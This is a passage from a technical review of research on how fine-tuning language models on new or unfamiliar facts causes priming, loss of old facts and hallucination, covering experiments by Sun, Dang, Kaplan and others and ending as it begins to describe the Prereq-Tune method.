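A model can also use a new fact where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming, after the psychological term for one experience influencing the response to a related one. Their test set, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts, most of them written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword appears in ten texts of each of 11 kinds, which range from plain true statements through falsehoods and fantastical stories to randomly shuffled words.

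Because the same word appears in 110 contexts, differences among those texts must come from the contexts rather than from the word's overall rarity.

One text states that hurricanes often build up cold air at their centre, which makes them popular gathering places, and ends by saying that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. While PaLM 2 was training on an ordinary task in batches of eight examples, Sun and colleagues replaced one example with this text in each of 20 consecutive batches. (They generally used 40 batches when the ordinary task was continued pre-training on Wikipedia.) They then gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences about colours. It now used vermilion for sand, human skin and polluted water, which it called "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". They repeated the procedure separately for every text.

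The priming score compares the keyword's probability before and after training, averaged over those unrelated prompts:

S_prime = average over prompts X of [ P_after(keyword | X) ÷ P_before(keyword | X) ]

A priming score of 1 means no spread. The memorisation score, S_mem, is the same ratio for the original text. As an invented example, suppose that before training "vermilion" has a probability of 0.00002 after "The color of the sand typically is" and 0.00001 after "The color of polluted water is". If training raises these to 0.01 and 0.001, the ratios are 500 and 100, and the priming score is their mean, 300. If the keyword's probability at the end of the hurricane text rises from 0.00001 to 0.9, the memorisation score is 90,000.

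A ratio can make a small change look large. In this example, the model would still call sand vermilion only about one time in a hundred, despite the score of 300. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled text from the trained models and counted how often the keyword appeared, and this count agreed with the score. In some cases, the new word replaced answers to which the model had given very high probability.

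They compared the priming scores with eight properties of each text measured before training, including its length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its context. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was above that. The pattern held for two sizes of PaLM 2, for a version already tuned to follow instructions, and for small Gemma and Llama models. If the threshold also applies to question answering, "Hubbard" in the earlier invented example, with a probability of one in ten thousand, would be well within the range that causes priming.

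When a text appeared in only one batch out of every 20, or one example in 160, the link between surprise and priming was clear after three appearances. The link persisted when the appearances were spaced more widely, up to one batch in 50. Two texts on different themes, inserted together, each caused as much priming as they did alone. When Sun and colleagues put a text in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the link was much weaker, though still visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician".

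The spread was limited. Training on a text about vermilion raised the word's probability far more on prompts about colours than on prompts about countries or jobs. But colour prompts also share words with the text. "The color of the sand typically is" repeats the phrase "the color", which comes right before "vermilion" in the hurricane text, so these results can't show whether the subject or the shared phrase raised the probability.

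A correlation across 1,320 texts doesn't show whether a low keyword probability causes priming or merely accompanies some other feature of strange texts. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting the 48 worst texts to make the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the correlation, although the rewriting also made the texts longer and changed their wording. Simple paraphrases also reduced priming, but by less.

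The researchers could not explain why surprise has this effect. Memorising a surprising word may require a larger change to the weights, since its probability must rise from perhaps one in 100,000 to nearly 1, and the spread may be a side effect of that change. If so, a model should prime more as it memorises more. Over the first five training steps, this was true of PaLM 2 but not of Llama or Gemma. Even in PaLM 2, dropping the largest weight changes after training reduced priming while leaving the text memorised.

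### One wholly unfamiliar category

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a single category of fact entirely new while keeping the other categories familiar. Neither Sun and colleagues, who measured where a new word turns up, nor Zucchet and colleagues, who measured how fast models lose old facts, had done this. Dang, Hu and colleagues built a dataset called Biography-Reasoning, for which they invented 3,000 people with four attributes each: birth year, death year, major and university. The names combine English first names with Chinese surnames, as in Darreus Hsiao, to make overlap with real people unlikely. A revised version of the paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026.

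Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They first taught it 2,000 of the people by continued pre-training, with up to 50 rewordings of each biography. Half of these were the known people used in fine-tuning, and the other half were held out for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown. For the baseline, they fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about the known people only. They then trained four more models the same way, except that in each they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about the unknown people. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent on the test people and on 1,000 real questions from EntityQuestions.

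| Attribute made unfamiliar | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about 54% of its baseline value on average. The other three attributes lost about 3%, and the real questions about 18%. Dang and colleagues give averages of 56%, 1% and 9%, so the effect on real questions is uncertain by a factor of two. Known examples in the training data probably protected the other attributes, but the real questions had no such protection. Qwen could answer each of the real questions at least some of the time, yet even the baseline model got only a fifth of them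 right. The earlier training on invented people, or the narrowness of the fine-tuning, had probably already caused most of the loss in accuracy on these questions, and the comparison measures only the further loss from the unfamiliar facts.

The loss on the affected attribute was no smaller in larger models: it was 50% in a Llama model with about one billion weights, 81% in Qwen 3 8B and 74% in the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, even though the two larger models trained for only one epoch at half the learning rate. In a similar experiment on four real Wikidata relations, the researchers had to estimate what the model knew by SliCK's method. The loss there was 37% on the affected relation, 3% on the others and 7% on the broader set of real questions.

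The loss on the affected attribute was 52% after one epoch, 56% after three, 53% after five and 49% after 20. Meanwhile, the share of unfamiliar facts that the model had memorised rose from about half after three epochs to more than 95% after 20. The damage within the category therefore came early and did not grow as the model learned the new facts, unlike the damage in the 2024 experiment. The loss on the other attributes was larger after 20 epochs (8%) than after five (2%), which is closer to the 2024 pattern, but it varied widely between models.

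### Why the same facts do less harm in mixed company

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unfamiliar facts within one attribute from 5% to 100%. They kept that attribute's remaining questions in the training data in the KeepKnown condition and deleted them in the RemoveKnown condition. If each attribute has one question for each of the 1,000 known people, then at 5% the KeepKnown model was trained on 50 unfamiliar and 950 familiar questions about majors, while the RemoveKnown model's only questions about majors were the 50 unfamiliar ones. Both models were also trained on 3,000 familiar questions about the other attributes, so unfamiliar facts made up less than 2% of either dataset.

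The RemoveKnown model did worse than the KeepKnown model at every share of unfamiliar facts below 100%, where the two conditions are the same. On the real questions, its accuracy fell sharply after only a few unfamiliar facts and then levelled off. The KeepKnown model's accuracy fell gradually at first, then steeply once most of the facts were unfamiliar. That agrees with the 2024 data, where the loss of accuracy also seemed to grow faster than the share of Unknown examples.

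Ghosal and colleagues' account of attention suggests why this happens. Fine-tuning on a familiar question about someone's major strengthens the model's attention to the person's name, while an unfamiliar one shifts attention to "major" and "study". All the questions about majors share those words, so the shifts add up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each familiar question pushes attention toward the name by 0.3 and each unfamiliar one pushes it away by 0.4. With 950 familiar and 50 unfamiliar questions, the total is 285 − 20 = 265 toward the name. With only the 50 unfamiliar questions, the total is 20 away from the name, because nothing in the data about majors offsets them. The total turns away from the name once unfamiliar questions exceed about 43% of the category. This would produce the slow and then steep decline of the KeepKnown models, although the real pushes change as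 the model learns.

Another explanation is that the 950 familiar questions repair damage of any kind by giving the model practice in recalling majors from its stored facts. The RemoveKnown model also had far less practice with that type of question. Training a model on 50 familiar questions about majors, and no others of that type, would show how much of the RemoveKnown model's loss came from lack of practice. Lack of practice is a weaker explanation for the results on the real questions, which were about other topics.

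The overall share of unfamiliar facts is a poor measure of the risk. A filter that removes 95% of them may leave the remainder concentrated in a category where the model knows nothing, such as the part numbers of a company's new product. Moving the new facts from supervised fine-tuning into continued pre-training doesn't avoid the problem. Dang and colleagues fed the same questions to the model as running text in a second round of continued pre-training. With the original settings the harm was mild, and accuracy on birth years fell from 65.5% to 56.0% when that attribute was unfamiliar. With ten times as much data it fell from 81.7% to 13.0%. Smaller batches and shorter text segments also made the harm severe. All three changes increase the number of weight updates, which Dang and colleagues think is the cause.

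### Wording and meaning

To test how far the damage spreads between tasks, Dang and colleagues also wrote three reasoning tasks per attribute, in which the model has to recall a fact and then use it. One asks for the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death, and another for the odd-positioned letters in the name of their major. They trained 12 models, each with unfamiliar people in one of these 12 tasks. Accuracy on the affected task usually fell sharply, for example from 67.7% to 9.1% on the anniversary task. Accuracy on the other reasoning tasks was nearly unchanged. It fell more on the plain questions, including those from EntityQuestions, than on the other reasoning tasks, even when the reasoning task concerned the same attribute.

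This makes more sense if the damage depends on wording than if it depends on subject matter. On average, 70% to 73% of the tokens in the plain questions also appeared in the affected task, compared with about 60% for the other reasoning tasks. To test this explanation, Dang and colleagues wrote variants of each task. For "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?" the closest variant is "Is Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?" Another keeps the words but asks about an even number, which reverses the answer. A third keeps the meaning but asks whether the year of birth, considered as an integer, belongs to the category of odd values. They trained a model on the original task with unfamiliar people and measured how much accuracy fell on each variant, compared with a model trained on known people.

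| Test task, compared with the task used in training | Token overlap | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1.00 | 25.57% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.80% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.61% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.65% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.90% |

Changing the words while keeping the meaning reduced the damage by 12.2 points, compared with only 2.2 for changing the meaning while keeping similar words. Because the researchers chose the variants, and each set of five shares one affected task, this is good causal evidence that wording matters far more than meaning here. However, the tasks in the last row also appeared in the fine-tuning data with known people, which may have protected them. This doesn't affect the fourth row, where the fall was almost as small. The evidence is also limited because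 every variant concerns the same attribute of the same kind of person, so "different meaning" covers whether a birth year is odd or even, but not unrelated subjects such as birth years and rivers.

The result is evidence against the simplest version of the guessing conjecture, in which fine-tuning teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge. Such a habit should harm answers to a reworded question about as much as answers to the original. The result fits better with interference between inputs that have similar internal representations, although a model could also learn to guess only on questions worded in a particular way. It also suggests that the effect of the vermilion text may have spread through the phrase "the color" as much as through the idea of colour.

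### Attention as a possible cause

Dang and colleagues think a shift in attention causes these effects. They measured how much attention the person's name receives when the model is about to produce the first token of the fact, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of Qwen's 28, where that attention is highest. As the share of unfamiliar facts rose, attention to the name fell along with accuracy, and both fell faster in the RemoveKnown condition. This correlation has at least two possible explanations. Lower attention to the name may cause the model to lose the answer, or fine-tuning may have damaged the information stored there, causing the model to attend to it less.

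They therefore intervened in training by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_CE + 25 × L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary next-token loss, and L_KL measures how far the outputs of the attention layers have moved from their values before fine-tuning. L_KL has a weight of 25, which keeps this movement very small. With this penalty, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute and on the real questions, even though training continued until it had learned more than 95% of its training answers or completed ten epochs. Changes in the attention outputs therefore contribute to the damage.

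The same experiment weakens the more specific claim about names. On the real questions, accuracy improved under the penalty, but attention to the names fell further than it did without the penalty. To investigate, Dang and colleagues applied the penalty to a model trained only on known facts, where it lowered accuracy by 3.67% and attention to names by 9.21%. They conclude that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and that the penalty blocks this useful change along with the harmful one. That explains the fall in attention, but the result still shows that a model can answer better while attending less to the name.

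Penalizing changes to an attention layer's output also restrains changes to the layers beneath it, including the feed-forward layers, because the output depends on them. Part of the benefit may therefore come from protecting stored facts directly.

Zucchet and colleagues considered the same explanation and largely rejected it. When they fine-tuned their model on 4,000 new people, its attention to names barely changed while its knowledge of the old people collapsed. They then trained a network without attention, a single feed-forward layer of 256 units, to match each of 8,192 random "names" with one of 30 values. Fine-tuning it on new pairs produced the same quick loss of old ones and the same partial recovery with replay. This shows that old facts can be lost without any change in attention, but not that the transformer lost them that way, since almost any small network forgets when it trains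 on new data alone.

The two groups may both be right about their own models. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on biographies in the same form the model had always seen, so its attention did not have to adjust to a new format. Dang and colleagues taught Qwen to answer questions, and because attention was still adjusting to that format, it could adjust in the wrong direction. When known facts added late in training restored both attention and accuracy in their models, accuracy also recovered on an attribute that those facts did not cover, which is hard to explain as rehearsal of that attribute's facts.

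## The 2026 test of three explanations for the lost facts

Zucchet and colleagues showed that a small network can forget old facts without any change in attention, and Dang and colleagues showed that holding attention steady reduces the forgetting. Neither result explains why learning a new fact would make a model forget an old one. In April 2026, Kaplan and colleagues, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and three other universities, tested three explanations against each other. They began by repeating the 2024 experiment on models with public weights.

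### The 2024 result on open models

Kaplan and colleagues sorted EntityQuestions facts with SliCK, using 20 prompts per question, and kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown ones. The facts covered four relations: the country a place is in, the capital of a country, the language of a work, and a work's country of origin. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. They held out another set of HighlyKnown facts from training. The base model had answered all of these correctly under every prompt, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning counts as a lost fact.

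In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two epochs, when the model had learned the answer format but hardly any of the unknown facts. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ended at 85–86% accuracy when trained with the unknown facts and 95–97% when trained without them.

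The models lost more of the facts they had recalled less reliably. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, the small Qwen's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%, and the two larger models lost 18 to 19 points. In the 2024 experiment, a model trained on the natural mix of facts also lost more MaybeKnown answers than HighlyKnown ones.

### What each explanation predicts

On the guessing account, the harm should depend on how many unfamiliar examples the model sees, whatever names appear in them.

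According to the storage account, a model's weights can store only a limited number of facts, so a model near that limit loses old facts when it learns new ones. If this is right, the loss should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind, whatever the new ones are about.

If interference explains the lost facts, fine-tuning should cause more loss when the new subjects closely resemble ones the model already knows. Even a large number of new facts should do little harm if their subjects resemble nothing the model knows.

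An experiment can therefore separate the three by varying the number of new facts and the names in them independently.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues invented towns and assigned each one to a real country at random, using each country about equally often. They gave some towns name-like labels, made by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They discarded any result that was a real place. The other towns had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds appeared in the same question format, "Which country is X located in?"

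They fine-tuned the small Qwen on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts. In every run the model learned all the invented facts and stayed above 90% on the known facts in its training data, so differences in forgetting can't come from one set being harder to learn. Accuracy on the held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like towns, but 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every size.

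The choice of answers affected the loss much less than the choice of town names. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the million-fact runs with invented country names and with random codes in place of countries. The loss was between 38 and 41 points for name-like towns, whatever the answers were, and about 4 points for identifiers.

The researchers made two intermediate kinds of town by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like town with tokens from the random identifiers. This let them test whether forgetting depends on the degree of resemblance or only on whether a name looks like a name. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine between the base model's internal representations of each kind of town and those of real cities. The cosine is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They also trained a simple classifier to tell real cities from other things and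 applied it to the invented towns. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of town.

| Kind of invented town | Cosine with real cities, last layer | Classifier's probability that it is a city | Points lost on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
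| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss of facts rises with the resemblance at each step. Kaplan and colleagues measured the resemblance in the base model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have caused it. The cosines gave the same order at every layer after the earliest ones. The classifier is weaker evidence because it gave this order only in the last few layers and was flat in one of two smaller repeat runs.

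These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the guessing account. The model was trained on a million identifiers to name a country without any basis, yet it kept nearly all its old answers. The results also count against the storage account, since a million identifiers and a million name-like towns should take up roughly the same capacity.

### How far the old representations move

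If new towns disturb similar old ones, the disturbance should be visible in the model's internal vectors. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the vector at the last token of each held-out subject, in layer 14 of Qwen's 28 layers, before and during fine-tuning on 10,000 invented facts. They measured drift as one minus the cosine between the two vectors, averaged over the held-out facts.

In the first epoch the drift rose to about 5% (a turn of about 18 degrees) for both kinds of town, probably because the model was learning the answer format. It stayed there with identifiers but kept rising with name-like towns, to about 11% (about 27 degrees), as the model learned the new facts. Self-distillation, a training penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy, held the drift at about 5% even with name-like towns and prevented most of the forgetting.

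The extra drift goes with the extra forgetting, but the measurement doesn't show which causes the other. Training moved the held-out subjects away from the new ones, lowering the average cosine between the two groups by about 0.09, although one might expect learning about Bergadena to make Milan more like it. The pairwise similarities among the old subjects also changed, by about 0.07 on average compared with 0.02 under self-distillation. Learning to tell the new towns from the real ones seems to have shifted the real ones relative to each other.

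### From one update to a law of forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why forgetting should depend on resemblance. They treat the model's store of facts as a single matrix, the W from the earlier description of a training step.

**The store.** Each subject x has a key kₓ, the vector that represents it inside the model, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. The store is the sum of one term for every known fact:

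W = Σₓ u_answer(x) kₓᵀ

To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every candidate y and returns the highest:

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

If all the keys were at right angles, only Milan's own term would contribute to the scores for the question about Milan. Real keys overlap, so other facts contribute too.

**One new fact.** A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ to W, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction of the answers the model currently predicts. Multiplying this addition by Milan's key gives the change in Milan's score for any country y:

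change in s_y(Milan) = η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ρ

Here ρ = ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩ is the inner product of the two keys, which measures their overlap. The middle factor depends on the answers and is the same for every old fact, so only ρ determines which old facts the change affects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output directions are at right angles and have length 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model initially gives Bergadena a probability of 0.5 for Italy and 0.1 for Greece. If the overlap ρ is 0.7, the step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.035, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.098. If ρ is 0.05, the lead shrinks by only 0.007.

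**Many new facts.** The pushes from M new facts add up to two parts. One is a systematic pull toward the new answers. Kaplan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this pull stays below a fixed limit however many facts there are, and it fades as the model learns them. The other part is a leak between answers. The output directions in a real model are not exactly at right angles, and two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. A push toward Peru therefore also nudges the scores for Italy and Greece slightly up or down. The nudges behave like a random walk, in which the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Each step has a size of about ηρ/√d, so the typical total is

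η √(S/d), where S = Σ ρ² = M × (average squared overlap)

**Forgetting.** Let m be Milan's margin, the lead that Italy's score had over the runner-up before fine-tuning. The model loses the fact when the accumulated disturbance exceeds this margin. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, then

probability of forgetting ≈ g( m ÷ (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should become more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin or longer vectors. The bell curve is a convenience with no proof behind it, so Kaplan and colleagues use the law only to rank conditions by how much forgetting they cause.

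Several results fit the law. MaybeKnown facts presumably have smaller margins, and the models lost more of them. Larger models use longer vectors, and they lost 11 or 12 points compared with 15 for the small Qwen, though they also differ in other ways. Each new fact pushes less as the model learns it, which explains why the loss of old facts levels off when the model has learned nearly all the new ones. Under the law, the answers affect only the size of each push, which is consistent with the small effect of replacing real countries with random codes.

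### The law against the numbers

The published figures are enough to check one ranking that the law predicts. For a fixed model, learning rate and set of old facts, only √S varies, and it is roughly the average overlap times the square root of the number of new facts. With the reported cosines as overlaps, √S is 0.71 × 100 = 71 for 10,000 name-like towns and 0.45 × 1,000 = 450 for a million identifiers. The law therefore predicts far more forgetting from the identifiers, but in the experiment they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like towns.

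This conflict remains however uncertain the averages are. A cosine can't exceed 1, so √S for 10,000 facts is at most 100. The average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so √S for a million identifiers is at least 450. By these figures, S grows only about 2.5 times more slowly for identifiers than for name-like towns, though Kaplan and colleagues write that it grows slowly with the number of identifiers.

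The account still holds if the overlap that matters is not the raw cosine in the last layer. To produce the observed ranking, an identifier's effective overlap with a real city must be less than a tenth of a name-like town's, but the reported ratio is 0.63. The paper's appendices suggest how the effective ratio could be lower. The matrix W stands in for many layers, each of which reads the key at its own depth, and the derivation lets the overlap differ from layer to layer. The raw cosines in the middle layers don't show a lower ratio, because when the researchers averaged over all the tokens of a name, every kind of town came close to the maximum similarity there. This suggests that all the representations share a large common component, so the useful measure is the overlap that remains after removing it.

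Suppose the common component contributes 0.44 to every cosine. The table gives the average overlap times the square root of the number of facts, before and after subtracting 0.44.

| Invented towns | Raw overlap × √count | Overlap without common part × √count | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 identifiers | 45 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 identifiers | 450 | 10 | about 4 |
| 10,000 with two tokens replaced | 58 | 14 | 3.8 |
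| 10,000 with one token replaced | 64 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 name-like | 71 | 27 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 name-like | 710 | 270 | 39 |

The last two columns now agree almost perfectly. The ranking holds only if the common part is between about 0.42 and 0.45, and at those values identifiers have almost nothing in common with cities beyond what all representations share. The calculation also uses the average overlap for every pair of towns. If individual overlaps vary widely around a small average, S is larger than calculated, and the error is greatest for the identifiers.

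The common part might do no harm in this experiment because the countries were balanced. Every new fact pushes along it, but the pushes raise the scores of all countries by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged. The derivation misses this because it assumes that every new fact has a different answer. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their data break this assumption, since a million towns must share a couple of hundred countries. They treat the repetition as loosening their bound on forgetting, but it may also remove most of the interference from the identifiers.

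I chose 0.44 to fit the data, so the agreement is no evidence for the account.

One could test this reading directly by measuring the cosine similarity between real cities and unrelated subjects, such as people or chemicals, in the base model. A value near 0.44 would support the reading, while a much lower one would leave the conflict unresolved.

### How much room a million facts take

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, offer a numerical check on the storage account. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on invented biographies and counted the facts in bits. For example, choosing one university from a list of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. From each model's accuracy they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of weights. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when they had seen each fact 1,000 times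 in training, and about 1 bit when they had seen it 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits and puts the range at 2 to 4.

At 2 bits per weight, the small Qwen can store about 3 billion bits. By the same counting method, each random identifier takes about 12 bits, because the million identifiers come from some 4.3 billion possible strings of eight hexadecimal digits. Recording which of 200 countries goes with it takes another 7.6 bits. A million such facts therefore need about 20 million bits, less than 1% of the model's capacity.

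Lack of room seems unlikely to explain a loss this large, though the model might already have been full. Even a full model would need to lose less than 1% of its contents to fit a million new towns, but the model lost 39 points when trained on the name-like towns. Small models do clearly lack the room, or enough exposure, to store much of what they read. Calderon and colleagues found that the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts in their test, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-weight version.

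This estimate depends on clean training data. When seven-eighths of the training text held nothing worth storing, Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. If the same reduction applied to Qwen, it could store about 75 million bits of useful facts, and a million towns would take up more than a quarter of that. In that case, the calculation alone couldn't rule out the storage explanation. The comparison between identifiers and name-like towns is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on an estimate of capacity.

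### Could the identifiers teach a separate habit?

The small loss with identifiers has another possible explanation. The identifiers all begin with "Loc_" and look like nothing in ordinary questions, so the model could learn to guess a country at random for such strings and keep its usual behaviour for everything else, including questions about real cities such as Milan.

Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that putting a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the loss of capacity caused by worthless text from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Their models learned to treat marked and unmarked text differently without being told what the marker meant. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned models also guessed mostly on unfamiliar questions.

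The intermediate towns only partly answer this objection. Forgetting rose gradually as the names became more city-like, which rules out a habit that switches on for one recognisable format. But a habit that spreads to new inputs in proportion to their resemblance to the training examples would produce the same gradient. That account is nearly the same as interference, since in both, training on Bergadena changes the answer for Milan because the model represents the two similarly. The two accounts still predict different wrong answers. If the model learned that Italian-sounding towns are in Greece and Japanese-sounding ones in Brazil, a single general habit of guessing would make it place both Milan and Osaka in a mixture of Greece and Brazil, whereas interference would make it place Milan mostly in Greece and Osaka mostly in Brazil.

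The experiment also can't show what happens to questions the model never could answer. Every held-out fact was one the base model knew, so the scores wouldn't change if the model became more willing to invent a location for an obscure real town. The original conjecture was mainly about such questions, and the experiment doesn't affect the evidence for it there, which comes from Kang and colleagues and from the refusal experiments. The results with identifiers do count against extending the conjecture to facts the model already knew, which was always its weaker part.

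The experiments with invented towns used one small model and one relation. Kaplan and colleagues chose a single relation to keep the question and the type of answer constant. The replication with real facts covers three models, but there they could not control how closely the new subjects resembled the old ones.

### Names, wording and other relations

The name Bergadena has no meaning, and it resembles Bergamo because the two names share a token. Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap between towns semantic, but their result is closer than the word suggests to Dang and colleagues' finding that the damage spread more between tasks with similar wording than between tasks with similar meaning.

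Dang and colleagues varied the wording of the question and always asked about the same kind of invented person, while Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the kind of name. Random identifiers did almost no harm even with identical wording, so shared wording alone is not enough to cause much damage. Similar names alone are not enough either, since changing the wording cut the damage from about 26% to 7%. Both findings make sense if the model looks up a fact with a vector that combines the subject and the question, as the usual picture of attention suggests. Two questions would then interfere strongly only if both their subjects and their wording were similar.

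The spread to new relations, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned a behaviour, is harder to explain this way, because questions about towns and founders share neither their wording nor their kind of subject. The associative-memory account still allows for some effect, since the common component of the keys links every subject to every other, and ordinary data would lack the balanced answers that may have cancelled this effect in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. The account would then predict a smaller loss on distant relations than on the trained ones, which matches the 2024 regression. A weak general habit of guessing alongside stronger local interference would produce the same pattern. Fine-tuning on invented towns and testing questions about founders would help to distinguish the two explanations.

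### Erased or harder to recall

A model that no longer says Milan is in Italy may have lost the fact or may only have stopped producing it. The associative-memory account implies that the model still stores the fact, at least at first. Fine-tuning adds new terms to W but leaves Milan's own term in the sum, so another answer can outscore Italy even while Italy's score stays high. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the forgetting may be a failure of recall, and that self-distillation may protect both the facts and the model's ability to recall them.

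One of their side results shows that fine-tuning can make facts harder to recall without adding any new ones. The small Qwen's accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts began at about 15% to 17%. Training only on HighlyKnown facts cut this to 4% or 5%, while training that included the unknown facts left it at about 14%. The HighlyKnown training added no new facts, so neither a shortage of room nor interference from new facts can explain the drop. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts made the model worse at recalling weakly known ones.

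Finished models also hold facts they don't state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared how often their classifier, which reads a model's internal activations, and the model's own probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The classifier did better by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Google's Gemma 2. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a probability of 0.76 to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. It gave almost none to "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, which never appeared in 1,000 samples. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

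When the researchers used the classifier to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the true answer to any list that lacked it. The study tested only the fine-tuned versions of the three models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning had hidden any of these facts.

Calderon and colleagues name new knowledge in later training as one possible reason why models fail to recall facts they have stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. If obscure facts have smaller margins, as seems likely, they would be most at risk under the forgetting law. But the study didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning either, and obscure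 facts might be hard to recall for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

The same study suggests two ways to test whether fine-tuning has erased facts from a model. The first is to ask multiple-choice questions. Models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia stated a fact (GPT-5 scored 74%, against 82.9% for the original order), but did equally well on both when they could choose from a list. A model that can't say where Milan is but picks Italy from four options has probably kept some trace of the fact, though it would be right a quarter of the time by chance. The second is to let a reasoning model think before answering. This recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models had missed, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. If thinking restored lost answers at the higher rate, the facts would still be in the weights. Kaplan and colleagues used non-reasoning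 models and ran neither test.

In the best evidence from fine-tuned models, Dang and colleagues added familiar facts late in training and saw the models recover lost facts. The recovery extended to attributes that the added facts did not cover, so at least some of the lost facts must have survived in the weights.

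## Training methods that add new facts and keep the old ones, 2024 to 2026

Filtering, early stopping and rewritten answers protect a model's old facts by keeping new ones out. They don't help a developer who wants the model to learn new facts, such as the details of a new product. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches those facts but makes the model worse at recalling old ones.

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tried to teach models new facts while keeping the old ones. They changed where the model stores the new facts, the wording and order of the training text, which weights training can update, and the loss function.

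### Learning the facts before the skill

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) introduced Prereq-Tune in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. The method addresses the mismatch that Gao described, in which the person who writes a training answer knows more than the model. Prereq-Tune teaches the model the missing facts before training it on the answer. It uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), small extra matrices that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed. Each matrix is a sum of a few products of the form u kᵀ, the same form as the update for one new fact in Kaplan and colleagues' account. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly.

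For a task such as writing biographies, the procedure has four steps.

1. Break each target biography into single statements, such as "John Estes was born in 1987". Have a stronger model paraphrase each one several times, so that the model learns the fact and doesn't just memorise one sentence.
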